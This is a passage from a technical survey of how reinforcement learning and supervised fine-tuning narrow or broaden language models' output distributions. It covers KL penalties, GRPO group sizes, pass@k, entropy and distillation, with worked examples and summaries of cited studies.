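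Kruszewski and colleagues report a real drop of this kind. They trained a 7-billion-parameter model to write proofs in Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check every step. GRPO without a KL penalty raised pass@1 on 200 held-out theorems from 55.3% to 70.0% and lowered pass@256 from 86.5% to 81.0%. The drop in pass@256 means that, in 256 attempts per theorem, the model proved 173 theorems at least once before training and 162 afterwards. Unless this loss is due to chance, the correct mass must have fallen on some theorems. The entropy of the proof commands also fell, from 2.81 to 1.64, but they calculated it over all the generated proofs, so the drop could reflect less variety in failed attempts as well as in valid proofs.

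Wu and colleagues count such losses question by question. Out of 3,404 questions, one RL-trained model with 1.5 billion parameters never solved 175 that its starting model had solved at least once, and solved 48 that the starting model had not. These counts show changes in correct mass, with some noise on questions that either model rarely solves. They don't show whether the trained model uses fewer methods on the 2,388 questions that both models solved.

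### A base model that already prefers one method

Suppose a base model solves quadratic equations correctly half the time, and 99% of its correct solutions use factoring and the rest use the quadratic formula. The filtered model, which gives only correct solutions, also factors 99% of the time. Its solutions vary little, but this is not mode narrowing, because the base model's correct solutions were split the same way. The chance of seeing a correct solution by the formula in eight samples rises from about 4% to 8%, because correct solutions are now twice as common.

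GX-Chen and colleagues would call this outcome mode collapse. They consider a distribution multimodal only if all high-reward answers have a high probability, so they compare the tuned model with an ideal in which every good method is common. They also note that when rewards are equal, the optimum keeps the base model's odds at every β, so weakening the penalty doesn't make the rarer method relatively more likely. Comparing the model with this ideal is more useful for someone who wants varied answers, since it hardly matters to them whether pretraining or RL caused the imbalance. To find out what RL changed, however, we have to compare the tuned model with the one it started from. If RL follows SFT, that is the SFT model, which already has any narrowing that SFT caused.

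The 99-to-1 case also shows why the right-answer part is not enough by itself. The table compares three tuned models that are always right.

| Factoring / formula | Right-answer part | Effective number of methods |
|---|---|---|
| 99% / 1% (filtered model) | 0 | 1.06 |
| 100% / 0% | 0.01 | 1.00 |
| 50% / 50% | 1.61 | 2.00 |

Spreading evenly over both methods gives a value about 160 times as large as losing one of them completely. The right-answer part can therefore be small even when a rare method is lost, and large without any narrowing. The entropy shows the direction of the change, but it also changes very little when a rare method disappears. The forward divergence, KL(a_R ∥ π_R), is more sensitive to such losses and becomes infinite if the tuned model gives a method zero probability. One can also sample many correct answers from both models and count the methods.

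### An answer that no one would ever sample

A language model gives every possible answer some probability, so the filtered model formally includes right answers that are too rare for anyone to find. Suppose the base model could write only one proof of a theorem, with a probability of one in a billion. The filtered model gives this proof probability 1, so training that raised the proof's probability to 1 would count as pure shaping.

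Most people would say that such a model had learned to prove the theorem. The definitions do not conflict with this, because they describe only how probabilities changed. A later section discusses whether the result is a new ability. The definitions are also a poor guide to what training can achieve here, because RL would almost certainly never sample the proof and so could not reward it. Even the exact optimum at β = 0.1 would give the proof a probability of 0.00002.

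Losing the one-in-a-billion right answer changes almost nothing if the prompt also has common right answers. The definition of narrowing therefore covers only right answers that the base model gave with a probability above some threshold. Wu and colleagues apply a threshold to whole questions, counting a question as accessible if the probability of solving it with one sample is above a chosen value ε. If the same rule is applied to methods with a threshold of 0.1%, a method that falls from 1% to 0.01% is lost, while one that falls from one in a million to zero was never accessible. Samples can only show that a method's probability is below some limit, as with the rare harmful answers discussed earlier.

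### How the literature uses these words

Researchers use "sharpening", "shaping" and "collapse" for several different changes. *Beyond Distribution Sharpening* (Mittal, Gagnon and Lajoie, 2026) defines sharpening as favouring answers that are likely under the base model, without outside feedback on whether they are correct. In the five-answer example, this kind of sharpening lowers the total probability of the correct answers from 0.50 to 0.31, because each wrong answer is more probable than any single right one. Mittal and colleagues found a similar effect on hard competition problems, where two methods that sharpen a model's output without training it did worse than ordinary sampling from a 4-billion-parameter model.

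Mittal and colleagues also study a target that combines sharpening with a reward, a(y)^α exp(v(y)/β), rescaled to sum to 1. With α = 1, this is the usual penalised optimum. With α = 2, odds of 3 to 1 between two right answers become 9 to 1, so the target itself is narrower than the base model. The claim that RL "merely sharpens" a model could therefore mean that RL removes wrong answers, favours likely answers of any kind, or does both.

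"Shape" can mean almost the opposite of what it means in "distribution shaping". Kruszewski and colleagues split a family of divergences from the filtered model into a "leakage penalty", which depends on the probability of wrong answers, and a "shape divergence", which depends on the relative probabilities of right answers. Distribution shaping reduces the leakage penalty and keeps the shape divergence at zero. "Reward shaping", an older phrase in RL, means adding extra terms to the reward.

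Papers differ most in what they mean by "collapse". *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) argues that a KL penalty prevents mode collapse because the optimum gives every answer a nonzero probability. By that standard, a model can give the same answer 99.9999% of the time without having collapsed. GX-Chen and colleagues require all good answers to be likely, so they reach the opposite conclusion about the same kind of optimum. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) attributes collapse to maximising the expected reward, and holds that the KL penalty counteracts it but needs careful tuning.

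Huang, Xu and Li (2026), in *All Work And No Play Makes Jack a Dull Boy*, use "collapse" both for concentration on a single strategy and for a sudden drop in accuracy late in training. They argue that the first causes the second, because a model needs a minimum number of usable strategies to stay accurate across a whole test set. This fits the example with methods A and B, where losing B lowers accuracy on the problems that need it. But on a single problem, concentrating on one strategy lowers accuracy only if that strategy often fails. Huang and colleagues group answers by how they respond to training updates, not by whether they are correct, so a model can also collapse in their sense onto a strategy that gives the wrong answer.

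## Why RL concentrates probability

RL with a right-or-wrong reward often concentrates probability on fewer of the correct answers, even though it could remove errors without changing the relative probabilities of the correct answers. Researchers have variously attributed this to the reward, the sampling of answers during training, the KL penalty and the limits of the model.

### The reward does not favour variety

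Every distribution that gives only right answers earns the same maximum reward on a prompt (see the background section). Dymetman describes the objective as completely flat over these distributions.

This indifference holds only when all right answers earn the same reward and there is no KL penalty. If the reward is graded and one answer scores highest, the only optimum is to give that answer every time, so the objective itself favours narrowing.

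When a broad and a narrow output distribution earn the same expected reward, an objective based only on reward gives both the same value. This explains why RL doesn't reverse narrowing, but something else must start it.

### The likelier answer pulls ahead

One such pull comes from on-policy training itself. Suppose the model has one adjustable score z for each whole answer, and a softmax turns the scores into probabilities π. If answer i earns reward r, the expected reward is the sum of π × r over all answers, which equals the correct mass μ when rewards are 0 or 1. Its derivative with respect to one score is

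$$\frac{\partial \mu}{\partial z_i} = \pi_i\,(r_i - \mu)$$

Gradient ascent in very small steps moves each score at this rate. For a right answer, r is 1 and the rate is π(1 − μ). The log-odds of two answers equal the difference between their scores, so for two right answers

$$\frac{d}{dt} \log \frac{\pi_1}{\pi_2} = (\pi_1 - \pi_2)(1 - \mu)$$

When two correct answers earn the same reward, the model samples the more likely one more often and so reinforces it more often. The gap between their probabilities keeps growing as long as the model still makes errors.

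Take two right answers with probabilities 0.20 and 0.05, and one wrong answer with probability 0.75. The log-odds initially grow at a rate of 0.15 × 0.75 = 0.1125 per unit of training time. The equations have an exact solution, which gives these values as accuracy improves:

| Correct mass | Odds of first to second right answer | Probability of second right answer | Entropy of all answers |
|---|---|---|---|
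| 0.25 | 4 to 1 | 0.050 | 0.69 |
| 0.50 | 6.1 to 1 | 0.070 | 0.90 |
| 0.90 | 16 to 1 | 0.053 | 0.53 |
| 0.99 | 51 to 1 | 0.019 | 0.15 |

The filtered model would keep the odds at 4 to 1 and give the second answer a probability of 0.20. In this model, the second answer gains a little probability as errors become rarer, then loses more than it gained. The pull weakens as errors disappear, but errors disappear so slowly that the odds grow without limit. Late in training, the odds grow roughly with the square root of training time.

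Wrong answers take longer to remove when their probability is spread over many answers. If 100 equally likely wrong answers share the 0.75, the odds reach about 98 to 1 by the time the model is right 90% of the time.

Sinha, Elango and Liu derive a more general version in *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning*. They show that the log-odds between any two outcomes change at the rate p₁a₁ − p₂a₂, where p is an outcome's probability and a is its reward minus the average reward. When both rewards are 1, this is the formula above.

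The paper's abstract describes the result differently, with the log-odds changing in proportion to the difference in reward. Under that rule, the odds between two equally rewarded answers would never change. The rule holds for the natural gradient, a different training method that rescales each step according to how it changes the probabilities. Narrowing among equally good answers therefore depends on using the ordinary gradient. The derivation also assumes a separate score for each answer, but in a real network answers share parameters, so training on one solution changes the probability of others.

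A KL penalty changes the objective and, if the odds among equally rewarded answers drift from the reference model's, pushes them back towards it. Sinha and colleagues' claim that collapse is inevitable, whatever the exploration strategy or regularisation, is therefore too strong.

Their experiments show this feedback. In a grid world with two equally rewarded destinations, 35 paths led to one and 7 to the other. GRPO with an entropy bonus found both early in training, but eventually went to the one with 35 paths nearly 100% of the time. They also trained Gemma-3 4B on problems with several valid hypotheses. GRPO's samples recovered 16% of the valid causal graphs, 32% of the valid 3D structures and 10% of the valid Boolean expressions. Dividing each reward by the outcome's frequency in its group, which cancels the factor π, raised these figures to 44%, 90% and 61%. However, the altered reward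 directly favours rare outcomes, so it could improve coverage whatever caused the narrowing. The comparison also includes only trained models, so it doesn't show how much coverage GRPO removed.

RL also concentrates probability on one of the formats that a model learns in pretraining. Researchers pretrained models from scratch on different mixtures of open datasets, then tuned them on mathematics with PPO, GRPO or expert iteration (repeated SFT on the model's own correct answers). Each model consistently converged on one dominant output distribution, which amplified patterns in its pretraining data. Models of different sizes converged on different distributions even with the same pretraining mixture, so the data alone doesn't determine which patterns are amplified. If one format also produces more correct answers than another, part of the convergence is the model making fewer errors.

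### Few rollouts per prompt

The derivation above uses the exact gradient, but real training estimates it from a few rollouts, often 8 or 16 per prompt. A rare right answer will be missing from many of these groups. Plyusov, Gorbatovski and colleagues (2026), in *F-GRPO*, calculate how often a group of N rollouts changes the model without including a given rare set of right answers. If the set has probability τ and the correct mass is μ, this happens with probability

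$$(1-\tau)^N - (\mu-\tau)^N - (1-\mu)^N$$

The first term is the chance that no rollout belongs to the rare set. The other two subtract the groups in which the rollouts are all right or all wrong, since GRPO learns nothing from them. For the second answer in the example, with τ = 0.05 and μ = 0.25, the result depends on N as follows:

| Rollouts per group | 2 | 8 | 32 | 128 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
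| Chance of an update that misses the rare answer | 0.30 | 0.56 | 0.19 | 0.001 |

Very small groups often produce no update, and very large groups nearly always include the rare answer. The risk is highest at intermediate sizes, which people commonly use.

Plyusov and colleagues simulated a softmax over 128,000 answers, of which 10,000 were right. The total probability of the right answers rose at every group size. But at intermediate sizes, the right answers that became less likely had held most of that probability at the start. With 131,072 rollouts per group, they had held almost none of it. Plyusov and colleagues caution that the group sizes at which the behavior changes depend on the starting distribution and don't carry over to language models.

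When GRPO subtracts the group's mean reward, the average update over many groups points in the same direction as the exact gradient, even if some groups miss a rare answer. The groups that include the answer raise its probability enough to compensate. Small groups make training more random, though, and an unlucky run can go without the rare answer for so long that it becomes too improbable to sample. Dividing by the group's standard deviation and clipping the update can also introduce bias.

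*RL Can Only Reinforce What It Sees Succeed* (2026) shows how much luck affects what RL learns. In its toy task, small models try to open chests and can switch to a hammer. When the switch was rare, each RL run learned it everywhere or not at all. The best predictor of whether a run learned it was the expected number of groups of attempts in which at least one used the hammer and succeeded. A second success in the same group added little. This count predicted the outcome better than the number of problems or attempts under all 12 changes to the training recipe, including a strong KL penalty and model sizes from 1.3 to 85 million parameters.

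If one attempt in 1,000 uses a behaviour successfully, about 0.8% of groups of eight attempts will contain a success. A run with 100 groups would produce fewer than one such group on average, and a run with 10,000 would produce about 80. The same experiments also show that RL can make a rare behaviour common once training happens to sample and reward it.

For language models, the evidence on group size is less direct. Plyusov and colleagues found that GRPO had a higher pass@1 but a lower pass@256 with eight rollouts than with two, both on AIME 2025 and on IFEval, a test of instruction following. This matches the predicted pattern, but pass@256 doesn't measure variety among right answers. In their maze experiment, pass@k fell even though each maze had only one right path, so a loss of variety among right answers can't explain that drop.

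### The dispute over the KL penalty

A KL penalty should limit this concentration, because the optimal policy under the penalty keeps the reference model's relative probabilities among equally rewarded answers. Three groups of researchers accept this result but disagree about why training with the penalty still narrows the output distribution.

GX-Chen and colleagues blame the target. If the base model strongly favours one right answer, so does the optimum at any penalty strength. Reversing the penalty and charging for KL(π_ref ∥ π) instead doesn't help the rarer answer either. The optimum then becomes

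$$\pi(y) = \frac{\beta\, \pi_{\text{ref}}(y)}{\Lambda - r(y)}$$

where Λ is a constant that makes the probabilities add up to 1. Right answers with equal rewards are again multiplied by the same factor, so their odds don't change. They also prove that the gradient of this objective is not a forward-KL gradient, so the usual intuition that forward KL covers all modes doesn't apply.

GX-Chen and colleagues describe collapse on their project page as the natural result of matching the target correctly, and they add in the abstract of the conference version that it happens regardless of the optimisation algorithm. Both claims hold only if the rewards are unequal or the base model is unbalanced. If the base model gives all its right answers the same probability and they all earn the same reward, the target also gives them equal probability.

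Their own experiment shows more narrowing than the target allows. They asked Qwen2.5-3B for a random integer, either 1 or 2, and rewarded both equally, so the target would have kept the base model's odds. But across a range of penalty strengths and random seeds, all but one of the ordinary runs ended up giving only one of the two numbers. Most of these runs settled on 1, which the base model favoured. The others apparently settled on 2, even though 2 is always less likely than 1 under the target. Something in the training process must have added to the imbalance.

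Dymetman considers the target sound and blames the model's inability to represent it, which statisticians call misspecification. Suppose a base model solves half of its equations by factoring, always correctly, and half with the quadratic formula, with a 20% chance of an arithmetic slip, and that training can change how often the model uses each method but can't remove the slips. The filtered model would still use the formula 44% of the time, always correctly, which the trained model can't match. Under the penalty, the trained model's optimal odds of using the formula rather than factoring are e^(−0.2/β), so it uses the formula 12% of the time at β = 0.1 and almost never at β = 0.01. As the penalty weakens, the target approaches the filtered model, but the best model that training can reach moves towards using only factoring.

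Dymetman illustrates the argument with a model that writes three tokens, each 0, 1 or 2. The output is right if the first and last tokens match. The model's choice of last token depends only on the second, so it can't represent the filtered model. At β = 0.2, gradient ascent put 97% of the probability on 000, 111 and 222, which have about half of the probability in the filtered model. At β = 0.1, it put 97% on 000 alone.

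The model's limits can explain why it drops some right answers here, but not why it goes from three sequences to one in the last step. A model that picks a first token and copies it twice is always right, and it can produce all three sequences in the base model's proportions. This makes it closer to the base model than one that writes only 000, so its penalised reward is higher at every β, but gradient ascent didn't reach it. Dymetman also found collapse at small β in a version of the model that could represent the filtered model exactly. Starting from the solution for a moderate β greatly reduced this collapse, so the result also depends on the path that training takes.

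Kruszewski and colleagues agree with Dymetman, one of their co-authors, that the target is sound. They attribute the concentration to using reverse KL with a restricted model. In the example of the two methods, fitting the model by forward KL from the filtered model would keep the formula at 44% but reach only 91% accuracy. Reverse KL with a small β reaches nearly 100% accuracy but loses the formula. Neither result is a mistake, because the restricted model cannot keep the formula at 44% and also reach nearly 100% accuracy.

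Experiments with Lean proofs tested a family of divergences between forward and reverse KL. Models trained with divergences close to reverse KL behaved much like those trained with GRPO, while models trained with divergences closer to forward KL kept more of the base model's coverage. For one theorem, the GRPO model wrote the same proof in all 16 samples. But the main GRPO run had no KL penalty, and without one there is no well-defined reverse KL to minimise. Adding a strong penalty (β = 0.1) made far fewer problems unsolvable. Since this penalty is based on reverse KL and still preserved coverage better than no penalty, the direction of the divergence seems to be only part of the cause of the lost coverage.

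### What would settle the dispute

Experiments can separate the proposed causes of this concentration, but they cannot show whether a tuned model should keep the base model's odds or make all good answers common.

The target can be tested on prompts where the base model divides its right answers fairly evenly, all right answers earn the same reward, and the KL penalty is active. The target accounts for the result if the odds between those answers stay the same, but not if they grow. The task with the numbers 1 and 2 comes close to this test and counts against the target as the full explanation. It also counts against misspecification, because the model could represent both answers: with an altered reward, many runs gave both numbers about equally often. That leaves the training process as the remaining explanation, at least for one-digit answers.

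Long solutions may be different. One could train the same network by SFT on a large sample from the filtered model and check whether it matches both the filtered model's accuracy and its odds. A mismatch would suggest misspecification, although it could also mean that the SFT run had not converged.

Kruszewski and colleagues propose a further test, which they leave for future work, in which training starts near forward KL and moves gradually towards reverse KL. If the final model keeps more variety than one trained near reverse KL throughout, the path of training affects how much variety survives. If both models end up equally narrow, the cause is probably the optimum for that type of model.

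Any such test also has to compute the penalty correctly. *A Comedy of Estimators* (Shah, Obando-Ceron et al., 2025) shows that common implementations don't follow the gradient of the intended objective. Training code estimates the KL divergence from samples, then either subtracts the estimate from the reward or adds it to the loss. The simplest estimator, the log-ratio of the two models' probabilities, gives the right gradient when used in the reward, but in the loss its average gradient is zero, so it has no effect as a penalty. GRPO uses a different estimator in the loss, which also gives a biased gradient, and GX-Chen and colleagues note that GRPO may have been estimating the forward KL by accident. Results from a run "with a KL penalty" are therefore weak evidence about the theory unless we know how the code applied the penalty.

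### Entropy loss during training

Narrowing often comes with a fall in entropy, and some researchers treat this fall as a cause in its own right. For a softmax, the entropy H changes at the rate

$$\frac{dH}{dt} = -\mathrm{Cov}_{\pi}\!\left(\log \pi_i,\; \frac{dz_i}{dt}\right)$$

Entropy falls when training mostly raises the scores of answers that are already likely. According to GX-Chen and colleagues, Cui and colleagues (2025) studied single policy-gradient steps and found that entropy decreases when likely actions also tend to have high advantages. In a language model, an action is usually a single token, so this can happen at every position in an answer.

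As the previous section showed, removing errors can also raise total entropy. In the table of exact solutions above, entropy first rises from 0.69 to 0.90 while the odds between the two right answers become more uneven. Someone monitoring only entropy would not see this narrowing until later.

Once entropy falls, further narrowing can become more likely because the rollouts are less varied. In the same example, a group of eight rollouts misses the second right answer 66% of the time at the start and 86% of the time when the model is 99% accurate. By then, however, 92% of groups contain only right answers and produce no update, which slows further change.

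### Rewarding right answers and penalising wrong ones

RL can make right answers more likely by rewarding them with 1 and wrong ones with 0, or make wrong answers less likely by giving them −1 and right ones 0. Averaged over all possible samples, both methods push any given model in the same direction, because the two rewards differ only by a constant, which doesn't affect the gradient of the expected reward.

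Individual updates are very different. In the example with right answers at 0.20 and 0.05, suppose each update uses one sampled answer and a step size of 0.1:

| Sampled answer | Probability | Change in log-odds when rewarding right answers | Change in log-odds when penalising wrong answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| First right answer | 0.20 | +0.085 | 0 |
| Second right answer | 0.05 | −0.115 | 0 |
| Wrong answer | 0.75 | 0 | +0.015 |

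Rewarding right answers and penalising wrong ones both raise the log-odds of the first answer over the second by an average of 0.011 per update. But the standard deviation is about seven times as large with rewards, because each update favours whichever right answer the model sampled. Penalising a wrong answer moves its probability to all the other answers, including any other wrong ones, and favours the likelier of them only slightly. Training on right answers alone therefore depends more on which answers the model happens to sample, and a few early successes for one solution method can give it a lead that on-policy feedback then widens.

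Real runs can also differ on average, because clipping, adaptive step sizes and repeated updates on the same batch all treat a few large changes differently from many small ones. Standard GRPO combines both kinds of update, with positive and negative advantages that sum to zero in each group.

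## What SFT does to the distribution

Under RL, the model trains on text it generates, which creates a feedback loop in which likely answers gain probability over less likely ones. Ordinary SFT doesn't have this loop because it trains on a fixed dataset. It can still narrow the model's output distribution, but it can also broaden it, depending mostly on what the dataset contains and the number of passes over it.

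### The target is the data

As the background section explained, the SFT loss is the forward KL from the data to the model plus a constant. For a single prompt, if q(y) is the share of the example answers that are y and π(y) is the model's probability of y, the average loss is

$$-\sum_y q(y) \log \pi(y) = H(q) + \mathrm{KL}(q \parallel \pi)$$

The constant H(q) is the entropy of the data. The base model does not appear in this expression, so if the base model often used a method that is absent from the data, that method survives only if training stops short of the optimum or never affects the method.

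Suppose a problem has three valid answers, A, B and C. The base model gives each of them with probability 0.20 and a wrong answer with probability 0.40, and the dataset contains only A. If the model has a separate score for each answer, as in the previous section, gradient descent raises A's score and lowers every other answer's score at a rate equal to that answer's probability. The exact solution gives these values as training proceeds:

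| A | B | C | Wrong answer | Correct mass |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.40 | 0.60 |
| 0.50 | 0.138 | 0.138 | 0.224 | 0.78 |
| 0.90 | 0.030 | 0.030 | 0.040 | 0.96 |
| 0.99 | 0.003 | 0.003 | 0.004 | 0.996 |

Accuracy rises throughout, but B and C disappear almost as fast as the wrong answer. They fall slightly more slowly only because they started out less likely. The filtered model would give each valid answer a probability of one third, and so would SFT on a dataset containing all three equally often. Pass@k rises on this prompt but can fall on others where only B's method works.

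*TMS* (2026) makes the same argument about single reference answers. On the MATH benchmark, it found that SFT raised pass@1 and sharply lowered the entropy of the final answers. Removing errors could also explain the lower entropy.

### Why repetition matters

Many datasets have only one answer per prompt, but SFT on them can still produce a model that uses several methods, because the model generalises across prompts. In the earlier example, 70% of the solutions factor an equation and 30% use the quadratic formula. Suppose the method was chosen at random for each prompt. On the first pass, the model can't predict the method, so it minimises its expected loss by matching these shares. On later passes, it can lower its training loss further by memorising which method goes with which prompt. That loss is lowest when the model gives the recorded answer to each prompt a probability of 1. What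 the model memorised doesn't help it predict the method for a new prompt, but it may still give one method a probability near 1.

In *Why Do Reasoning Models Lose Coverage?*, Nguyen, Shojaee and colleagues (2026) tested this idea with small models of 0.5 and 1 billion parameters. Each problem was a set of equations such as m = n + 12, arranged in chains that branched from one starting variable, and the task was to find the value at the end of one chain. The training solutions began at the branching point, which the researchers call a "fork in the road", and followed the right chain without giving a reason for the choice. As training went on, pass@1 rose steadily, while pass@k at larger k rose and then fell. By the end, the models were highly confident at the fork whether or not they had chosen the right branch.

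This confidence can lower pass@8 without changing pass@1. A model that picks each of two branches with probability 0.5 has a pass@1 of 50% and finds the right branch within eight attempts 99.6% of the time. If it instead picks one branch with probability 0.99, and that branch is right on half of the problems, its pass@1 is still 50% but its pass@8 is only 54%.

When the solutions worked backwards from the target, so there was no fork, pass@k stayed close to 100%. It also stayed high when the solutions kept the forward order and added a short reason for each choice, so the order itself was not the cause.

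Nguyen and colleagues then trained models on school word problems, with half of the solutions in ordinary language and half in Python code. When each problem had a solution in only one style, pass@k at large k rose and then fell sharply over the epochs, and the models put increasing probability on one style for each test problem. Pass@k fell only slightly when each problem had solutions in both styles. Both datasets had the same 50–50 mix overall, so counting the methods in a dataset isn't enough to predict how many the model will keep using on a given problem.

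### Pass@1 rises while pass@k falls

Dang, Baek and colleagues (2025) give the most detailed account of this pattern in *Weight Ensembling Improves Reasoning in Language Models*. They trained Gemma-2-2B and Qwen-2.5-0.5B for ten epochs on 30,000 rephrased GSM8K and MATH problems with worked solutions, and usually drew 100 answers per test problem at temperature 0.8. Pass@1 kept improving with longer training, but pass@4 and pass@32 peaked much earlier.

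For Gemma on GSM8K, three other measures of diversity fell as training continued: the share of distinct final answers, the share of distinct sequences of arithmetic operations, and the variety of the text embeddings. The model moved towards a single worked solution for each problem. The measures cover wrong answers as well as right ones, so part of the fall comes from errors disappearing.

Uneven success rates lower pass@k, as an earlier section showed, and Dang and colleagues express this as a bound. If p is the success rate on a problem and the averages run over all test problems, then for k of at least 2

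$$\mathbb{E}[\text{pass@}k] \le 1 - \Big( \big(\mathbb{E}[1-p]\big)^2 + \mathrm{Var}(p) \Big)^{k/2}$$

They call the average error rate "bias" and the variation in success rates between problems "variance". At k = 2 the two sides are equal. Suppose an early checkpoint has a 50% chance of solving each problem on any attempt, while a later one always solves 60% of the problems and never solves the rest. The average error falls from 0.5 to 0.4, but the variance rises from 0 to 0.24. Pass@1 therefore rises from 50% to 60%, while pass@2 falls from 75% to 60%.

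In their experiments, SFT likewise lowered the average error and pushed success rates towards 0 and 1. This would be expected if a model keeps giving the same answer, because that answer is either right or wrong. For larger k, the formula gives only an upper limit, which can be loose. At k = 4, the limit for the later checkpoint in the example is 84%, but its true pass@4 is still 60%. Higher variance alone therefore doesn't prove that pass@k has fallen.

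They attribute the overconfidence to overfitting and illustrate this with a linear classifier that has 1,000 inputs. Once the classifier separates the training examples perfectly, it can keep lowering its loss by enlarging its weights, which pushes its predictions towards 0 or 1. On test examples, pass@1 continued to rise while pass@k fell.

The proposed remedy, called WiSE-FT, is to average the parameters of an early and a late checkpoint. Usually, the checkpoint after the first epoch and a later one were weighted equally. With a suitable mix, the averaged model had a higher pass@1 than the last checkpoint and a higher pass@k than the early one. On MATH-500, Gemma's averaged version also did 5–7% better than its last checkpoint when a reward model or a majority vote chose among several samples. Raising the temperature to 1.5 reduced the variance but increased the average error, whereas averaging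 the parameters reduced both. These results don't explain why averaging the parameters helps.

Pass@k fell partly because samples repeated the same answers. Two ordinary samples from Qwen's last checkpoint included the right answer 55% of the time, while the model's two most probable final answers would have included it 73% of the time.

### A loss of diversity after one epoch

A model can also lose variety without seeing any example twice. Klypa and Cherednichenko trained six models for one epoch on Alpaca, a set of about 52,000 instructions with responses, then sampled ten short answers to each test prompt. The table shows how much the phrasing of these answers overlapped, with a higher score meaning less variety.

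| Model | Stories, before | Stories, after | Short questions, before | Short questions, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 12B | 11.4 | 22.5 | 12.7 | 44.5 |
| OLMo 2 13B | 12.3 | 24.5 | 13.9 | 45.0 |
| Pythia 12B | 9.3 | 23.8 | 8.4 | 35.9 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 11.5 | 22.6 | 12.2 | 44.5 |
| Qwen3 8B | 24.9 | 22.3 | 31.5 | 44.9 |
| Phi-4 14B | 13.8 | 24.8 | 17.6 | 46.6 |

The models started at very different levels, but on the stories they all ended between 22 and 25. We would expect this if the data, not the base model, determine how varied the answers become. That would also explain why Qwen3, which was already near that level, was the exception on stories. Klypa and Cherednichenko give a different but compatible explanation, which is that Qwen3's earlier post-training made it attempt step-by-step reasoning even when asked to continue a story.

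The general loss has two proposed causes. The model may neglect rare patterns in the fine-tuning data, and it may forget part of what it learned in pretraining. Forgetting follows from forward KL, because that objective doesn't reward anything outside the data. The optimum of forward KL reproduces rare patterns at their true frequency, so neglect of them would have to come from stopping early or from overfitting to the common patterns.

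Their evidence is that changing the loss to counter either problem restored some variety. On the stories, a loss that gives more weight to poorly predicted tokens cut Mistral's overlap from 22.5 to 16.8, and one designed to limit forgetting cut it to 14.3. However, they prove that training with the second loss is equivalent to applying ordinary SFT to a sharpened copy of the model's distribution. At the optimum, the sharpened copy matches the data, so the model itself is flatter than the data and would give more varied answers even if ordinary SFT caused no forgetting. The overlap score also measures only wording, and a judge model rated the base models' answers lower, so some of the variety that SFT removed was poor text.

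### Several answers per prompt

If the trouble is having only one answer per prompt, adding more should help. *Reasoning Path Divergence* kept the training set at 300 solutions and varied the number of different solutions per problem from one to five. The improvement over one solution per problem was largest at three and shrank beyond that, since more solutions per problem meant fewer problems.

*Verification Limits Code LLM Training* (2025) kept the set of coding problems fixed and trained on one, two or five solutions to each. Training on two or five solutions gave a higher average pass@1 than training on one. More solutions per problem therefore don't necessarily reduce single-sample accuracy, although the benefit may come partly from having more training text.

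### Traces from a stronger model

A student can gain methods through distillation that its base model never used, and lose others that the teacher doesn't use. In the Olmo 3 models, which the next section compares stage by stage, SFT on traces from two teachers removed 62% of the base model's diversity, compared with 38% for the SFT stage of the ordinary instruction model. Karouzos and colleagues think the loss was larger because the two teachers write so uniformly.

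A model fine-tuned on the outputs of several teacher models can learn all of their styles without learning when to use each one. DeepSeek's distilled R1 models learned from DeepSeek-V3, which tends to reason straight through, and from R1, which often stops to check its work. Nguyen and colleagues found that the first word of the answer largely determined which style the distilled models used. Starting with "Okay" led to long answers with a lot of checking, and starting with "To" led to short, direct ones. On arithmetic in unusual number bases, the models usually used the direct style, although forcing them to use the longer one improved their performance by up to 60%.

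Dang and colleagues also tested distillation by training Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct for five epochs on 114,000 questions with answers by R1. On AIME 2024, the model gave fewer distinct answers as training went on, but pass@k did not fall. Pass@1 grew at a constant rate, while improvement at k = 16 and k = 32 slowed.

### The model's own correct answers

Rejection-sampling fine-tuning draws answers from the base model, discards those the checker rejects, and applies SFT to the rest. Because the accepted answers are samples from the filtered model, this kind of SFT minimises the forward KL from the filtered model to the trained one, as Kruszewski and colleagues point out. With unlimited samples and a flexible enough network, it would be pure distribution shaping.

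Training on a limited number of sampled answers changes the target distribution. If the base model solves a problem 1% of the time, 16 attempts all fail 85% of the time, and the problem drops out of the training set. If developers keep every correct answer, a problem with a 90% success rate contributes 90 times as many examples as one with a 1% success rate. If they keep only four correct answers per problem, a method used in 10% of the correct answers is missing from those four 66% of the time. Keeping one answer per problem and training on it for many epochs recreates the single-reference example. Repeating the procedure with the updated model can add to these losses, because a method missing from one round tends to be rarer in the next.

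If a model trains on independent samples of its own, with no filtering for correctness, the target is the distribution it already has, so in theory the average update should be close to zero. Fithian, Skobelev and Han (2026) ran this as a control in *Don't Repeat Yourself*, using Qwen3-4B-Instruct and five samples per problem on three coding benchmarks. Pass@100 changed by +0.7, +1.8 and −3.4 points. Some change is unsurprising, since they drew the samples at temperature 0.8 with top-p 0.95, which makes the target slightly sharper than the model's own distribution.

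In their main experiment, the model saw its earlier attempts at a problem and wrote a different solution each time. They then removed the earlier attempts from the prompt and trained the model on all five solutions, still without a checker:

| Benchmark | pass@1 before | pass@1 after | pass@100 before | pass@100 after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HumanEval+ | 75.7% | 73.5% | 85.1% | 96.0% |
| MBPP+ | 66.5% | 64.8% | 74.9% | 87.4% |
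| DS-1000 | 35.7% | 29.3% | 50.7% | 63.2% |

The programs that passed the tests also became more varied in structure. On HumanEval+, the average distance between their syntax trees rose from 0.07 to 0.26 on a scale from 0 to 1. This measure excludes failed programs, so the increase shows that the model spread its probability over more kinds of correct answer. The control used the same loss function, so the difference came from the data.

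### Why studies disagree

Papers reporting that SFT "expands" a model often use a different baseline from those reporting that it "collapses" one. Fithian and colleagues started from an instruction-tuned model whose correct programs were already very similar. When they repeated the experiment on nine models, the six with the least varied programs gained 2.8 to 21.5 points of pass@100, while models that were already diverse did not benefit. Dang and colleagues measured the fall in pass@k from its peak during SFT, so their last checkpoint can be narrower than the one after the first few epochs and still solve more problems than the model did before SFT.

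The number of epochs matters less when the training data are varied. With five different solutions per problem, pass@100 on HumanEval+ was 95.7%, 96.3% and 95.5% after one, two and three epochs. But training on each example only once isn't enough to keep a model's answers varied, as the single epoch on Alpaca shows.

Studies also measure diversity at different levels. In the run on R1's answers, the number of distinct final answers fell while pass@k rose, so the same model could be called less diverse or more diverse, depending on the measure. Distillation can also teach a student new solution methods while making its wording more uniform. Yue and colleagues' distilled model, discussed in a later section, solved problems that its base model did not, but this is little evidence of how many ways it could solve each one.

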